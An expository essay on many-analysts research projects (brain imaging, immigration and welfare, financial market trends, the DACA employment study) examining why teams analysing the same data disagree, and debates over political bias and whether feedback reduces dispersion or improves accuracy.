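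Differences in the strength of evidence still matter, because a z-statistic of 3.2 gives much more reason to believe in an effect than one of 1.6. The organisers measured how much the z-statistics varied between teams at each voxel, and in many places the variation was several times what they would expect from collecting new data. Nobody can tell from the submitted maps whether the teams disagreed about the size of the effects, because the organisers did not require teams to submit their estimates and standard errors separately. A team with a low z-statistic may have found a smaller effect, or the same effect with more uncertainty.

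### Teams whose maps did not match

Hypotheses 1 and 3 share a map because they concern the same effect in different brain regions. For these hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed roughly the reverse of the majority's pattern, and another seven showed patterns that bore little relation to any other team's.

The organisers traced most of the reversed maps to mistakes in the statistical model. Four of the seven teams had not properly separated the effect of the potential gain from the brain's overall response to the task. The regions that respond to gains tend to become less active during tasks, so mixing the two effects can reverse the result. Two other teams had included several variables correlated with the gain, which changed the meaning of the estimate, and the seventh did not give enough detail to check. Mistakes may have affected other answers too, since three teams changed five of their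 answers from yes to no after the project ended.

Hypothesis 6 is harder to reconcile with the idea that the teams' maps agreed and only their yes-or-no answers differed. The organisers sorted the maps into three groups by similarity. In the largest group, of 47 teams, 17% answered yes, compared with 83% in a group of 12 and 60% in a group of 5. Teams with different maps tended to give different answers, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the disagreement.

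Differences in computers and software versions probably explain little of this. Le Bartz Lyan, Temple and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Variability in Neuroimaging Analysis Pipelines with Software Product Lines*, reran three teams' pipelines on different processors and with different software versions. Voxel values changed by at most 0.01. All three pipelines used SPM, so the test does not show the effect of switching to FSL. Nobody has rerun most of the other teams' pipelines. By late 2025, the project rebuilding the pipelines had reproduced only a limited number because the teams' descriptions of their methods left out too much.

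One response to the disagreement is to combine all the maps into one. The 70 analyses can't be treated as independent studies, however, because they all used the same dataset. If K independent z-statistics each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 1/K. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. With 55 teams and a correlation of 0.4, close to the average for hypothesis 1, the variance is 0.41, compared with 0.018 if the teams were independent. An average z-statistic of 1 is therefore 1.6 standard errors from zero rather than 7.4.

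Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues allowed for this correlation and found significant activity somewhere in the brain for every hypothesis except the ninth, though not always in the predicted region. For hypothesis 5, the activity covered 2,101 of the 3,402 voxels in the vmPFC, which is consistent with 84% of teams answering yes. For hypothesis 1, it covered none of those voxels, although 37% of teams had answered yes.

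The result also depends on how researchers combine the maps. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, tried five methods on 55 teams' maps for hypothesis 1. Three methods that weight every team equally found significant activity in 9% to 14% of voxels, using a lenient cutoff that 5% of voxels would pass by chance. The other two, which give less weight to teams whose maps resemble many others because near-copies are thought to add little information, found activity in 48% and 60% of voxels, mostly because of the teams with reversed maps.

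In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 pipelines on scans of people making simple movements. The resulting maps were more uniform, and the five methods gave almost the same answer on them, 28% to 31% of voxels. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default. That seems right for the gambling data, where the unusual maps came largely from mistakes, but it would be a poor rule if a minority had spotted a problem everyone else had missed. Agreement among the teams would not show that they were right, because nobody knows which of the nine hypotheses are true.

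### What researchers expected

Before publishing the results, the organisers tested whether researchers could predict them. They set up two prediction markets, one for 83 members of the analysis teams, who knew only their own team's results, and one for 65 researchers who had not taken part. Each trader received tokens worth $50 to buy and sell shares in the nine hypotheses. A share paid out the fraction of teams that had answered yes, so its price was a forecast of that fraction.

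A program set the price at e^(s/100)/(e^(s/100) + 1), where s is the number of shares it had sold minus the number it had bought back. Every price therefore started at 0.50. Buying the first 20 shares cost about 10 of a trader's 100 tokens and raised the price to 0.55.

Both groups expected far too many yes answers. The final prices averaged 0.60 among team members and 0.69 among outsiders, while the actual share of teams answering yes averaged 0.28. For hypothesis 3, team members forecast 74% and outsiders 88%, but only 23% of teams answered yes. The team members ranked the hypotheses in nearly the right order (correlation 0.96), but with only nine hypotheses, the outsiders' correlation of 0.55 could be chance. Prices moved further from the true values over the ten days of trading. Traders who rated themselves as experts in brain imaging earned no more than the others.

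The organisers found that teams with positive results were not overrepresented among the traders. For the first four days, the trading pages gave the wrong direction for hypotheses 7 and 8, which may have distorted those two prices but would not explain the forecasts for the other hypotheses. Traders may have relied too much on the published literature. An earlier experiment with the same design as the first group's had reported the effects in hypotheses 1, 3 and 5, but of these, most teams in the new study found only the effect in hypothesis 5. Teams also misjudged how similar their results were to those of other teams. On hypothesis 1, where they split 26 to 44, the median similarity rating was 7 out of 10.

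## Immigration and welfare: 73 teams and the question of political bias

In the soccer study, team leaders' expectations had little connection with their results. Immigration is a harder test because many researchers have political views about it. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates differed, and the organisers could explain very little of the variation. In 2026 Nate Breznau, who was one of the organisers, and the economist George Borjas argued that the teams' political views explained part of it. Critics replied that this finding depended on how the two had classified four teams.

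### The survey and the answers

The data came from the International Social Survey Program, which asks people whether the government should be responsible for six things: jobs, health care, housing, support for the old, support for the unemployed, and reducing income differences. The organisers supplied up to five waves between 1985 and 2016, covering 31 countries. They added two measures of immigration, the share of immigrants in the population (the stock) and the net change in that share (the flow).

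The 161 researchers came mostly from sociology and political science, and 83% had taught data analysis. Each team first reproduced part of a well-known 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly failed to support the hypothesis. Each team then designed its own test and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of the result.

One team decided after preliminary checks that the data could not test the hypothesis, and another team's models failed to produce numbers. The other 71 teams reported 1,253 estimates, with each team reporting between 1 and 124. Many ran at least 12 models, one for each combination of the six survey questions and the two immigration measures. About 25% of the estimates were negative and statistically significant (as the hypothesis predicts), 17% were positive and significant, and 58% were not significant.

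The teams also had to state a conclusion. Sixteen gave separate conclusions for stock and flow, making 89 in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12. (The article gives the share in support as 28.5%, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.) The organisers let each team decide what counted as rejection, and most used the word when they had found no clear effect. Some of the disagreement is therefore about wording, because a team with inconclusive results could reasonably have chosen either "rejected" or "not testable".

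### 107 decisions and 95% of the variance

To find out why the estimates differed, Breznau and colleagues recorded 166 decisions across all the models, such as the survey question used, the countries and years included and the type of regression. They also counted team characteristics, such as expertise and attitude to immigration, as decisions. No two models were identical. The researchers set aside 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made and used the other 107 to predict the estimates. Since 107 variables are too many for 71 teams, they added the variables in groups and kept only those that improved the prediction enough to justify the extra complexity.

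Design decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that the results depended on a "hidden universe" of small, idiosyncratic decisions, many of which researchers do not notice making.

But a regression program given the same data and instructions returns the same number, apart from a few methods that use random draws. A complete record of a team's decisions would therefore determine its estimate. If the recorded decisions explain almost none of the variation in the teams' estimates, either the record is missing important decisions or the statistical model could not capture how the recorded ones combine.

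Analytic decisions can determine the estimates in combination even if each explains none of the variance by itself. Suppose a team gets +0.05 if it uses the immigrant stock with all countries, or the flow with only European ones, and -0.05 with either of the other two combinations. The average is then zero for stock, for flow, and for each set of countries, so a regression that considers the two decisions separately will explain none of the variance. Breznau and colleagues tested pairs of decisions and found none that improved on their main model, but 71 teams are too few to test many larger combinations.

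They also ran a simulation that gives another reason to treat the 95.2% as weak evidence for decisions that nobody recorded, although they used it as a benchmark and did not draw this conclusion. A program generated 2,304 models by varying a list of decisions, and the same kind of analysis explained just over 16% of the variance in the results. Most of the variance went unexplained even though the program had made every decision itself and none was hidden. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that a later simulation by Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues, in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, confirmed that single choices explain little and combinations explain much more.

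### How much variation was there?

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, questioned Breznau and colleagues' description of "massive variation", because 90% of the standardised estimates lay between -0.037 and 0.037. In those estimates, a one-unit increase in immigration went with a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation, under a fifth of the usual benchmark for a "small" effect. The survey has tens of thousands of respondents, so even a tiny estimate can be statistically significant, and, as with the brain scans, similar results can lead to different conclusions.

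Mathur and colleagues added that much of the remaining variation might be sampling error. After removing it with meta-analysis methods, they estimated that 90% of the underlying effects were between -0.014 and 0.014. This second range deserves more caution than the first because all the teams had the same survey. Two teams that make identical choices get identical estimates, however noisy the survey is. Using a different sample, for example by leaving out a group of countries, is also one of those choices. Subtracting sampling error as if each estimate came from its own data can therefore remove some of the disagreement that the project set out to measure.

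The organisers, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke, accepted the main point in *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023). They wrote that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, and that their participants had also relied on significance. The share of a team's estimates that were significant explained 25% of the variation in conclusions, far more than anything else they measured. So just over a quarter of the conclusions supported the hypothesis even though almost all the effects were tiny.

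In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, and a comparison between countries can differ from a comparison of one country over time. Engzell also pointed out that much of the variation was between models from the same team. Brady and Finnigan's original study had reported 174 estimates with a similarly broad range, so that article alone already showed how much the specification mattered.

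Breznau and Rinke answered that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variance, which they considered enough to matter because each team's conclusion would normally become the headline of an article. Breznau and colleagues had failed to explain 82.4% of this between-team variance, or about 9% of the total. Most of the 95.2% left unexplained is therefore variance among the models that individual teams ran, often on different survey questions. Breznau and Rinke say nobody has yet tested well enough to know whether a more precise question would have brought the teams' results closer together.

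### Views on immigration and estimates of its effects

Before the researchers received any data, the organisers asked them whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, only 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6. They called it anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2, except for two teams that also had a pro-immigration majority. They called the rest moderate.

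| Teams | Number of teams | Models | Mean estimate | Mean peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigration | 9 | 134 | -0.019 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 31 | 544 | -0.008 | 0.35 |
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 575 | 0.014 | -0.33 |

A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes. The groups' mean estimates are close, but their extreme estimates differ more. Among the anti-immigration teams, 11.9% of estimates were both significant and in the lowest tenth of all estimates, compared with 2.8% among the pro-immigration teams.

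Borjas and Breznau's main analysis was a regression of the form

AME = αI + controls + error

AME is the average marginal effect estimated by one model, and I is the team's attitude to immigration. Pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' (standard error 0.031, p = 0.008), after controlling for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and mix of academic disciplines. A difference of that size is like moving from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.15, so the data are compatible with anything from a small difference to a very large one.

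In their 2022 article, Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results. Borjas and Breznau attribute this to the article's main regression, which held the design decisions fixed. If a team's politics influence its results through its choice of design, the design is a mediator, like a player's position in the soccer data, and controlling for it hides the effect. That is a sound criticism of the regression, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Breznau and colleagues also correlated attitudes with each team's average estimate, without controlling for design, and again found nothing significant.

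To show how politics could have affected the estimates, Borjas and Breznau picked out five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one measure;
- whether to use the stock or the flow of immigrants;
- whether to use a multilevel model that allows for differences between countries and years;
- whether to include all available countries;
- whether to include the 2016 wave.

The teams used 58 combinations of these five choices. For each combination, Borjas and Breznau averaged all the estimates that teams had obtained with it and called the result its expected estimate. Pro-immigration teams chose combinations with expected estimates 0.058 higher than the combinations anti-immigration teams chose, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. When Borjas and Breznau measured politics by the share of a team's members on each side, the five choices accounted for 54%.

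Both percentages may be too high. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages come entirely from these teams' estimates. If those estimates were low for another reason, such as a choice other than these five, the calculation would still count this as an effect of the five.

Other participants gave the peer scores before the teams saw one another's results. Four or five of them rated each design from a verbal description, without knowing who had proposed it or what it had found. Moderate teams scored highest. Borjas and Breznau suggest that politics lowers the quality of research, but they also offer a less damning explanation. Moderate teams tended to stay close to the conventional design that everyone had just reproduced, and reviewers may have marked other teams down for unusual designs, even though an unusual design can be better.

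The data don't show whether any team chose its design to get a particular result. Borjas and Breznau say that researchers may stop looking once they find a result that makes a good story, and that their politics may affect which stories appeal to them. Researchers' expectations seem to have mattered less than their political preferences. The organisers had also asked them whether they believed the hypothesis, and their answers had almost no correlation with their views on immigration law (-0.08) and no significant effect on their estimates.

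Supporters of immigration may not all have wanted the same result, though. A commenter on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it might reduce support for welfare programmes. A negative estimate would have suited any such libertarians among the participants.

Even if the effect is real, it leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Borjas and Breznau's main regression, which includes political views and all the controls, accounts for about 7% of the variance in the estimates.

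### Four teams with nobody to compare them with

Auspurg and Brüderl, who had earlier reanalysed the soccer data, were not convinced by the new result either. Their 2026 paper, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but traced the association to three modelling decisions. The first is how Borjas and Breznau controlled for academic discipline.

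They had sorted the teams into categories by the lead author's field and the mix of fields among the members. The regression gives each category its own baseline and compares teams within it. Suppose a pro-immigration team is the only one in its category and reports an average estimate of -0.10, contrary to the ideology hypothesis. The program sets the category's baseline to fit that team, so the -0.10 has no effect on α. The team's models still count towards the 1,253 observations in the published table, so a reader would not notice that its estimate had no effect.

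Auspurg and Brüderl found four such teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. They called this a coding error, and when they corrected it, the association was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 article. According to the blog post, they estimated 84 models, and the association was significant only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

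Auspurg and Brüderl were also suspicious because the association became significant only after Borjas and Breznau controlled for discipline. This can happen, but it needs an explanation, and they say the original article doesn't give one. Borjas and Breznau do say that training may influence both a researcher's politics and the methods they prefer. That is a general reason to control for discipline, but it doesn't predict that doing so would strengthen the association.

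The *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* show that the size of this change depends on how a team's politics are measured. With the team's average score on the immigration question, the association without controls is 0.00. With the three types of team, the gap without controls is already 0.05, though uncertain (standard error 0.03), and controlling for discipline alone raises it to 0.10.

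Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that their critics had presented no new evidence that called for a correction. They had already acknowledged that their sample was small and that the original project was not designed to test for political bias. In their supplement, they classified teams only by the lead author's discipline, which uses fewer categories, and the gap was still significant, at 0.068 with a standard error of 0.028. This would answer the criticism well if none of the four teams was alone in its category under the simpler scheme.

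In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) go further. They note that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found none of them robust, which they take as a sign that Auspurg and Brüderl may be biased themselves. This is a fair concern, but people who check other people's work usually pick results they already doubt, and Auspurg and Brüderl's record does not affect what happens to the 80 estimates.

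### What a recount can settle

Some of this dispute can be settled without judgement because the data and code are public. Anyone can count the teams in each discipline category, check whether four teams are each the only one in theirs, and rerun the regression with those teams grouped differently. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right about the count, the estimated effect of politics is based on 67 teams, not the 71 the article describes.

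It is less clear whether to call this an error. The comment's wording changed from "were excluded" in an earlier preprint to "were effectively excluded" in the later version, which is more accurate because the four teams' rows stayed in the dataset. Borjas and Breznau could argue that controlling for discipline is meant to compare researchers with similar training, so a team with no match should not affect the comparison. Even so, they should have told readers that four teams were effectively excluded and that including them changes the result.

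Inspecting the data or the code can't settle how to weight the estimates. Suppose one pro-immigration team reports a single estimate of 0.10 and another reports nine estimates of zero. Their average is 0.05 if each team counts equally and 0.01 if each estimate does. Borjas and Breznau counted each team equally, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how a typical team behaves. Someone interested in a typical published estimate has reason to count the estimates equally, and a third analyst might give more weight to the precise ones. These are different estimands, and checking the code can only confirm that it applies the chosen weights correctly.

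The outcome measure also involves judgement, but the estimates can be checked for plausibility. Borjas and Breznau treat their estimates as the change in the probability of supporting social programmes for each additional percentage point of immigrants. A tenth of the estimates are below -0.071. Taken literally, -0.071 means that a ten-point rise in the immigrant share would reduce support by 71 percentage points, when average support in the 2006 survey was about 80%. An effect anywhere near that size is hard to believe. Since the teams differ most clearly at the extremes, the finding of political bias depends heavily on estimates that few people would take literally.

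Both sides tried to settle the matter by running many models. Borjas and Breznau ran 883, and the association was significant in 88% of them at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant association in three. These results hardly conflict, because the two sets of models are so different. Borjas and Breznau varied the controls, the measure of politics and the categories for discipline, but they derived every outcome from the same version of the estimates, which was one of the choices their critics disputed. Running more models of the same kind would have made their percentage look more solid without answering that objection.

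With only nine anti-immigration teams, a few teams can decide the result under any choice of weights, so these data probably can't show whether political views influenced the estimates. A better test would need many more researchers who favour tougher immigration laws, and some may have been reluctant to say so in a survey whose organisers could see their answers. It would also need to separate the effect of political views from the effects of training, experience and other factors correlated with them. Organisers cannot randomly assign political views to people, but they can instruct an AI analyst to prefer one conclusion.

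## Financial markets and economics: measuring disagreement and trying to reduce it

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measured disagreement between analysts in a form comparable to the standard error, which readers already allow for in a published estimate. The project gave 164 teams the same 17 years of trading data, then used feedback to try to reduce their disagreement. A second large project, on American immigration policy, tried stricter instructions and ready-cleaned data. Both projects ended with less disagreement on most measures, but neither could check whether the answers had become more accurate.

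### Six trends in one market

The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied records of 720 million trades made from 2002 to 2018 in futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies. Each team estimated the average yearly percentage change in six features of this market. Some features were fairly precise, such as clients' share of the trading volume, but for others, such as "market efficiency", each team had to choose its own measure. Every team had one or two members, at least one of whom had a doctorate in finance or economics. Everyone who finished became a co-author, whatever they found.

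Menkveld and colleagues define the *nonstandard error* as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, the width of the range that contains the middle half of them. Suppose five teams estimate a yearly change of -7%, -4%, -1%, 0% and 9%. The middle half runs from -4% to 0%, so the nonstandard error is 4 percentage points.

Suppose also that a typical team reports a standard error of 2 points. The middle half of a bell-shaped distribution spans 1.35 standard errors, so if one team repeated its analysis on many new samples, the middle half of its estimates would span 1.35 × 2 = 2.7 points. In this example, estimates vary more across analysts than across samples.

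The interquartile range is useful because one absurd estimate hardly affects it. If the fifth team had reported 900% instead of 9%, the standard deviation would have risen from 6 to about 400, but the nonstandard error would still be 4. In the real study, one team reported that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year.

The table compares the two kinds of uncertainty for each trend, in percentage points a year. The last column gives the nonstandard error after three rounds of feedback.

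| Trend | Nonstandard error at first | Same range from sampling (1.35 × median standard error) | Nonstandard error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Realised spread (roughly, the gross profit of traders who post prices for others to accept) | 7.5 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Clients' share of volume | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Realised spread on clients' orders | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
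| Share of clients' orders that accept a posted price | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 21.4 | 13.1 | 1.1 |

Menkveld and colleagues describe the two kinds of uncertainty as similar in size. That is fair overall, but the nonstandard error was about twice the standard error for market efficiency and clearly smaller than it for the two shares. A precise question seems to reduce disagreement but not remove it. Even for clients' share of volume, 70% of teams counted contracts while 30% added up their value in euros.

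### Defensible choices and plain mistakes

To find out which choices mattered, the organisers asked each team what it had chosen at the main decision points and then reran simplified versions of the teams' analyses. The rerun estimates varied about as much as the teams' own. But they poorly predicted what any particular team had reported, so the teams must also have differed in ways the questionnaire missed.

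Some of the influential choices were clearly defensible. In an efficient market, prices should follow a random walk, in which past changes don't help predict the next one. The variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time, so price changes over five minutes should have five times the variance of changes over one minute. Many teams measured efficiency by how far the actual ratio differed from the expected one. When the organisers compared short periods, such as seconds and minutes, almost every analysis showed a decline in efficiency. When they compared days with months, about half showed an increase. Both results could be right, because the teams were estimating different things under one name, as in the soccer study, and a market can become less efficient from second to second without doing so from month to month.

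Teams also differed in how they calculated percentage changes in negative numbers. If clients' trading revenue goes from -100 to -110, an analyst can call this a 10% increase, because the absolute value has grown, or a 10% decrease, because clients are worse off. About 21% of teams took the first approach and 79% the second, and no other choice affected the revenue estimates as much. Menkveld and colleagues suspect that many teams never noticed they had a choice.

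Averaging percentage changes, as 60% of teams did, is harder to defend. Suppose a measure falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100. The changes are -50% and +100%, so the average change is +25%, even though the measure ended where it began. The problem grows when an analyst averages daily changes and scales the result up to a year. It gets worse if the measure is sometimes close to zero, because percentage changes from a tiny base can be enormous in either direction. In the reruns for market efficiency, this method gave a median trend of -4.56% a year from yearly data, -200% from monthly data and -23,000% from daily data, though not all the teams that averaged percentage changes used daily data. Using logarithms or fitting a straight line avoids the problem.

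Menkveld and colleagues call the nonstandard error "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because no analysis is right in an absolute sense. That description fits the choice between seconds and months, but a trend of -23,000% a year looks like a mistake. The nonstandard error includes both, and a good way to reduce it would remove the mistakes while leaving the defensible differences visible.

### Which teams agreed, and whether they saw it coming

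A certification agency called Cascad reran each team's code and scored how well it reproduced the reported results. The average score was 64.5 out of 100, but most teams' code reproduced their results either almost perfectly or hardly at all. 34 outside researchers, most of them senior, also rated the teams' papers. The nonstandard error was 25% smaller for each standard deviation increase in the reproducibility score, and 33% smaller for each standard deviation increase in the ratings.

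The teams' credentials were a weaker guide. Teams that scored higher on an index of publications, experience, seniority and team size had a slightly larger nonstandard error (2.8% per standard deviation), though they reported fewer extreme estimates. Teams that had published in top journals disagreed with one another more than other teams did. Menkveld and colleagues suggest that these researchers may be more inventive, or may delegate more work to assistants.

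These findings also depend on a choice of method. In the organisers' preregistered analysis, most of the links with quality were not significant. After comments from the journal's referees, the organisers switched to a method that is less sensitive to extreme values. This is a sensible choice for data with such extreme outliers, but the evidence for the links would be stronger if the original analysis had found them too.

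The organisers also asked the teams to predict the standard deviation of everyone's estimates, with a chance of winning $300 for a prediction within 50% of the true value. The predictions were 72% too low on average. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because hardly anyone could have foreseen an estimate of 74,491%. But even with the highest and lowest 2.5% of estimates removed, at least three-quarters of the teams predicted too little variation on five of the six trends. The exception was clients' share of volume, the most straightforward trend. Researchers who underestimate disagreement this much have little reason to mention it when they publish.

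### Does feedback bring analysts together?

After submitting their first results, the teams went through three more rounds. In the first, they received written comments from two of the outside researchers and could revise their work. In the second, they saw the five highest-rated papers, without the authors' names, and could revise again. In the third, they could submit any final estimate they believed, even one from another team's paper, without providing code.

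By the end, the nonstandard error had fallen by 47% on average, and the range containing the middle 80% of estimates had fallen by 68%. Most of the changes from one round to the next were not significant, so it is unclear which round was responsible. For clients' share of volume, however, the nonstandard error rose from 1.2 to 1.7.

Menkveld and colleagues credit the feedback with reducing disagreement, but every team received it, so there is no control group. Some teams might have found their own mistakes without it, given a few more months. The final round also allowed copying, which makes estimates more alike without any new analysis.

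Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested peer review against a control group. Their 146 teams each completed three versions of a task, and after each one the organisers randomly chose two-thirds of the teams to review each other's work in pairs. Review had no consistent effect on how much the estimates varied. Paired teams' estimates converged more than those of teams without a review after the first task, but less after the second.

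This treatment was milder than the one in finance. Each team had one reviewer, who was another participant, and fewer than 30 teams per task revised their work. The result still casts doubt on whether written comments caused much of the convergence in finance. Seeing the five best papers may have done more, as it did in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), which repeated the finance study with 150 AI agents.

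### One policy, three sets of instructions

Huntington-Klein and Portner mainly wanted to find out which stage of an analysis produces the disagreement. They asked teams to estimate how a 2012 American policy, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), affected full-time employment. The policy allowed some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children to work legally. All the teams used the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and looked at people born in Mexico.

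In the first task, the teams could choose their own approach. In the second, the organisers told them to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 when the policy began with people aged 31 to 35 who met every requirement except age. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second. For example, if full-time employment rose from 60% to 66% in the younger group and from 62% to 65% in the older one, the effect would be 6 - 3 = 3 percentage points. In the third task, the teams used the same design on a dataset that the organisers had already cleaned, with both groups marked.

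| | Free choice | Prescribed design | Prescribed design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Width of that range | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Middle half of sample sizes | 61,600 to 356,787 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 17,379 to 17,382 |
| Share of estimates that were significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

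Huntington-Klein and Portner's headline figures give more weight to precise estimates and show the same pattern, with widths of 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4.

The organisers had expected the prescribed design to reduce disagreement, but the range became slightly wider. They read the teams' code and found that fewer than a third had defined the eligible group exactly as instructed. Some departures were tiny, such as including people who arrived at 16 when the rule said before their 16th birthday. Others were serious. Four teams counted non-veterans as eligible where the rule said veterans, probably because they had misread a code in the survey. The estimates in this task clustered around two values, one close to the results of the first task and one close to those of the third. Teams that had followed the definition exactly were more likely to be in the cluster close to the third task's results.

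This makes data preparation a plausible source of much of the disagreement. In the second task, the groups were defined for the teams, so all of them should have ended up with about 17,400 observations, yet a quarter used more than 48,000. A reader would probably not notice the difference, since articles usually describe the statistical model in more detail than the data cleaning. Huntington-Klein and Portner add that published code often starts from data that has already been cleaned, so it doesn't show these choices either.

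The evidence on the estimates themselves is weaker. The drop in their variance was not statistically significant, and their standard deviation did not fall (9.5, 10.0 and 10.1 points), because a few extreme estimates remained in every task. All the teams also did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the narrowing.

The teams also submitted 333 different sets of control variables in 435 analyses, but which variables they included made little difference to the average estimate. There was little sign that particular teams leaned in one direction, as the correlation between a team's estimates in the first and third tasks was only 0.02. Huntington-Klein and Portner separately looked for links between the researchers' backgrounds and their estimates, using different methods, and both found almost nothing. The main exception was that users of the programming language R reported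 more extreme estimates than users of Stata, another statistics package.

### Other people, other experiments

Even if all analysts agreed, results could still differ because studies use different populations and designs. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) compared variation from populations, designs and analysis, using 70 projects that repeated a study in many laboratories, 11 that tested a hypothesis with several experimental designs, and five many-analysts studies. Differences in design and in analysis each added at least as much uncertainty as sampling did, while differences between populations added less.

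As a rough calculation, suppose that design and analysis each add an independent variance equal to the sampling variance. The total variance is then three times the sampling variance, so the full standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times the published one. Adding some variation between populations brings the multiple closer to 2. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *New publication*, a conservative reading of the findings means doubling published standard errors and confidence intervals.

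The estimate for analysis comes from only five projects, and Holzmeister and colleagues warn that all their estimates are very uncertain. *Competition and moral behavior* gives some independent support for the role of design. The study randomly assigned participants to 45 experimental designs, all meant to answer the same question. If every design had measured the same effect, the statistic Cochran's Q would have been around 44. It was 161.5, even though the researchers analysed all the designs in a standard way.

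The result for populations is more doubtful. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua object in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that the amount of variation depends on which populations researchers sample. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues agree in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025) that most of the laboratories recruited people in rich Western countries, which may have made populations look more alike than they are, but they dispute their critics' figures.

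### Less disagreement, more truth?

It is tempting to treat falling dispersion as a sign that analysts are getting closer to the truth. The relationship between the two is simple to write down:

average squared error = (average estimate - true value)² + variance of the estimates

Suppose the true effect is 3, and three teams estimate it as 1, 3 and 5. Their average is right, and their average squared error is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. After a round of feedback, all three settle on 5. The variance of their estimates falls to zero, but the average squared error rises to 4. Organisers who don't know the true effect can measure only the variance, so the feedback would look to them like a complete success.

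Something like this could have happened in the DACA study. Between the first and third tasks, the range of the middle half of the estimates narrowed by 1 percentage point, but the median rose from 3.0 to 5.0. The instructions made the typical team more accurate if the true effect is about 5, but less accurate if it is about 3. The effect being estimated may also have changed, since the first task was about everyone eligible and the later ones were about people in their late twenties.

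The prescribed comparison could itself cause errors. People aged 26 to 30 are earlier in their careers than people aged 31 to 35, so their full-time employment might have risen faster even without the policy. If it would have risen by 2 percentage points more, a team that followed the instructions without adjusting for this would overestimate the effect by 2 points. Cleaning the data would bring the teams' estimates closer together without reducing this error.

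An error in the organisers' instructions also spread to most of the analyses. To qualify for the policy, as the organisers defined it, people had to have finished high school or served in the military, but the instructions for the first task left this rule out. Of the 145 teams in the analysis, 115 applied no education or military condition, and only three applied the full rule. Those three reported some of the highest estimates, with a median of 27 percentage points. The rule was probably not the reason, because teams that applied it in the second task had a median of 3.2. But anyone who judged the teams by how closely they matched the majority would have marked these three down for applying the correct rule.

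In the finance study, feedback probably improved accuracy at the extremes. Estimates of thousands of per cent a year are almost certainly wrong, and dispersion fell most among the outlying estimates. Changes in the middle of the distribution are harder to judge. The median trend in the realised spread moved from zero to -2.3% a year after all the teams had seen the same five papers. Other teams may have adopted better methods from those papers, but they could also have copied any flaw the papers shared.

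Huntington-Klein and Portner favour clearer standards for preparing data, but warn that untested standards could "reduce variability around wrong answers." They don't think researchers should aim for complete agreement, since an analyst may have a good reason to depart from the usual method. Researchers could test a standard, or a form of feedback, by giving teams simulated data with a known effect and checking whether their estimates move towards it.

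## One hundred published findings: how common disagreement is

The organisers of the projects on red cards, brain scans, immigration and markets chose their own questions. Researchers who want to study disagreement have reason to pick a complicated dataset and a question with no agreed method, so these projects may be the worst cases. There were also few such projects to generalise from. When Holzmeister and colleagues looked for many-analysts studies in the social sciences with comparable effect sizes, they found three papers, covering five hypotheses.

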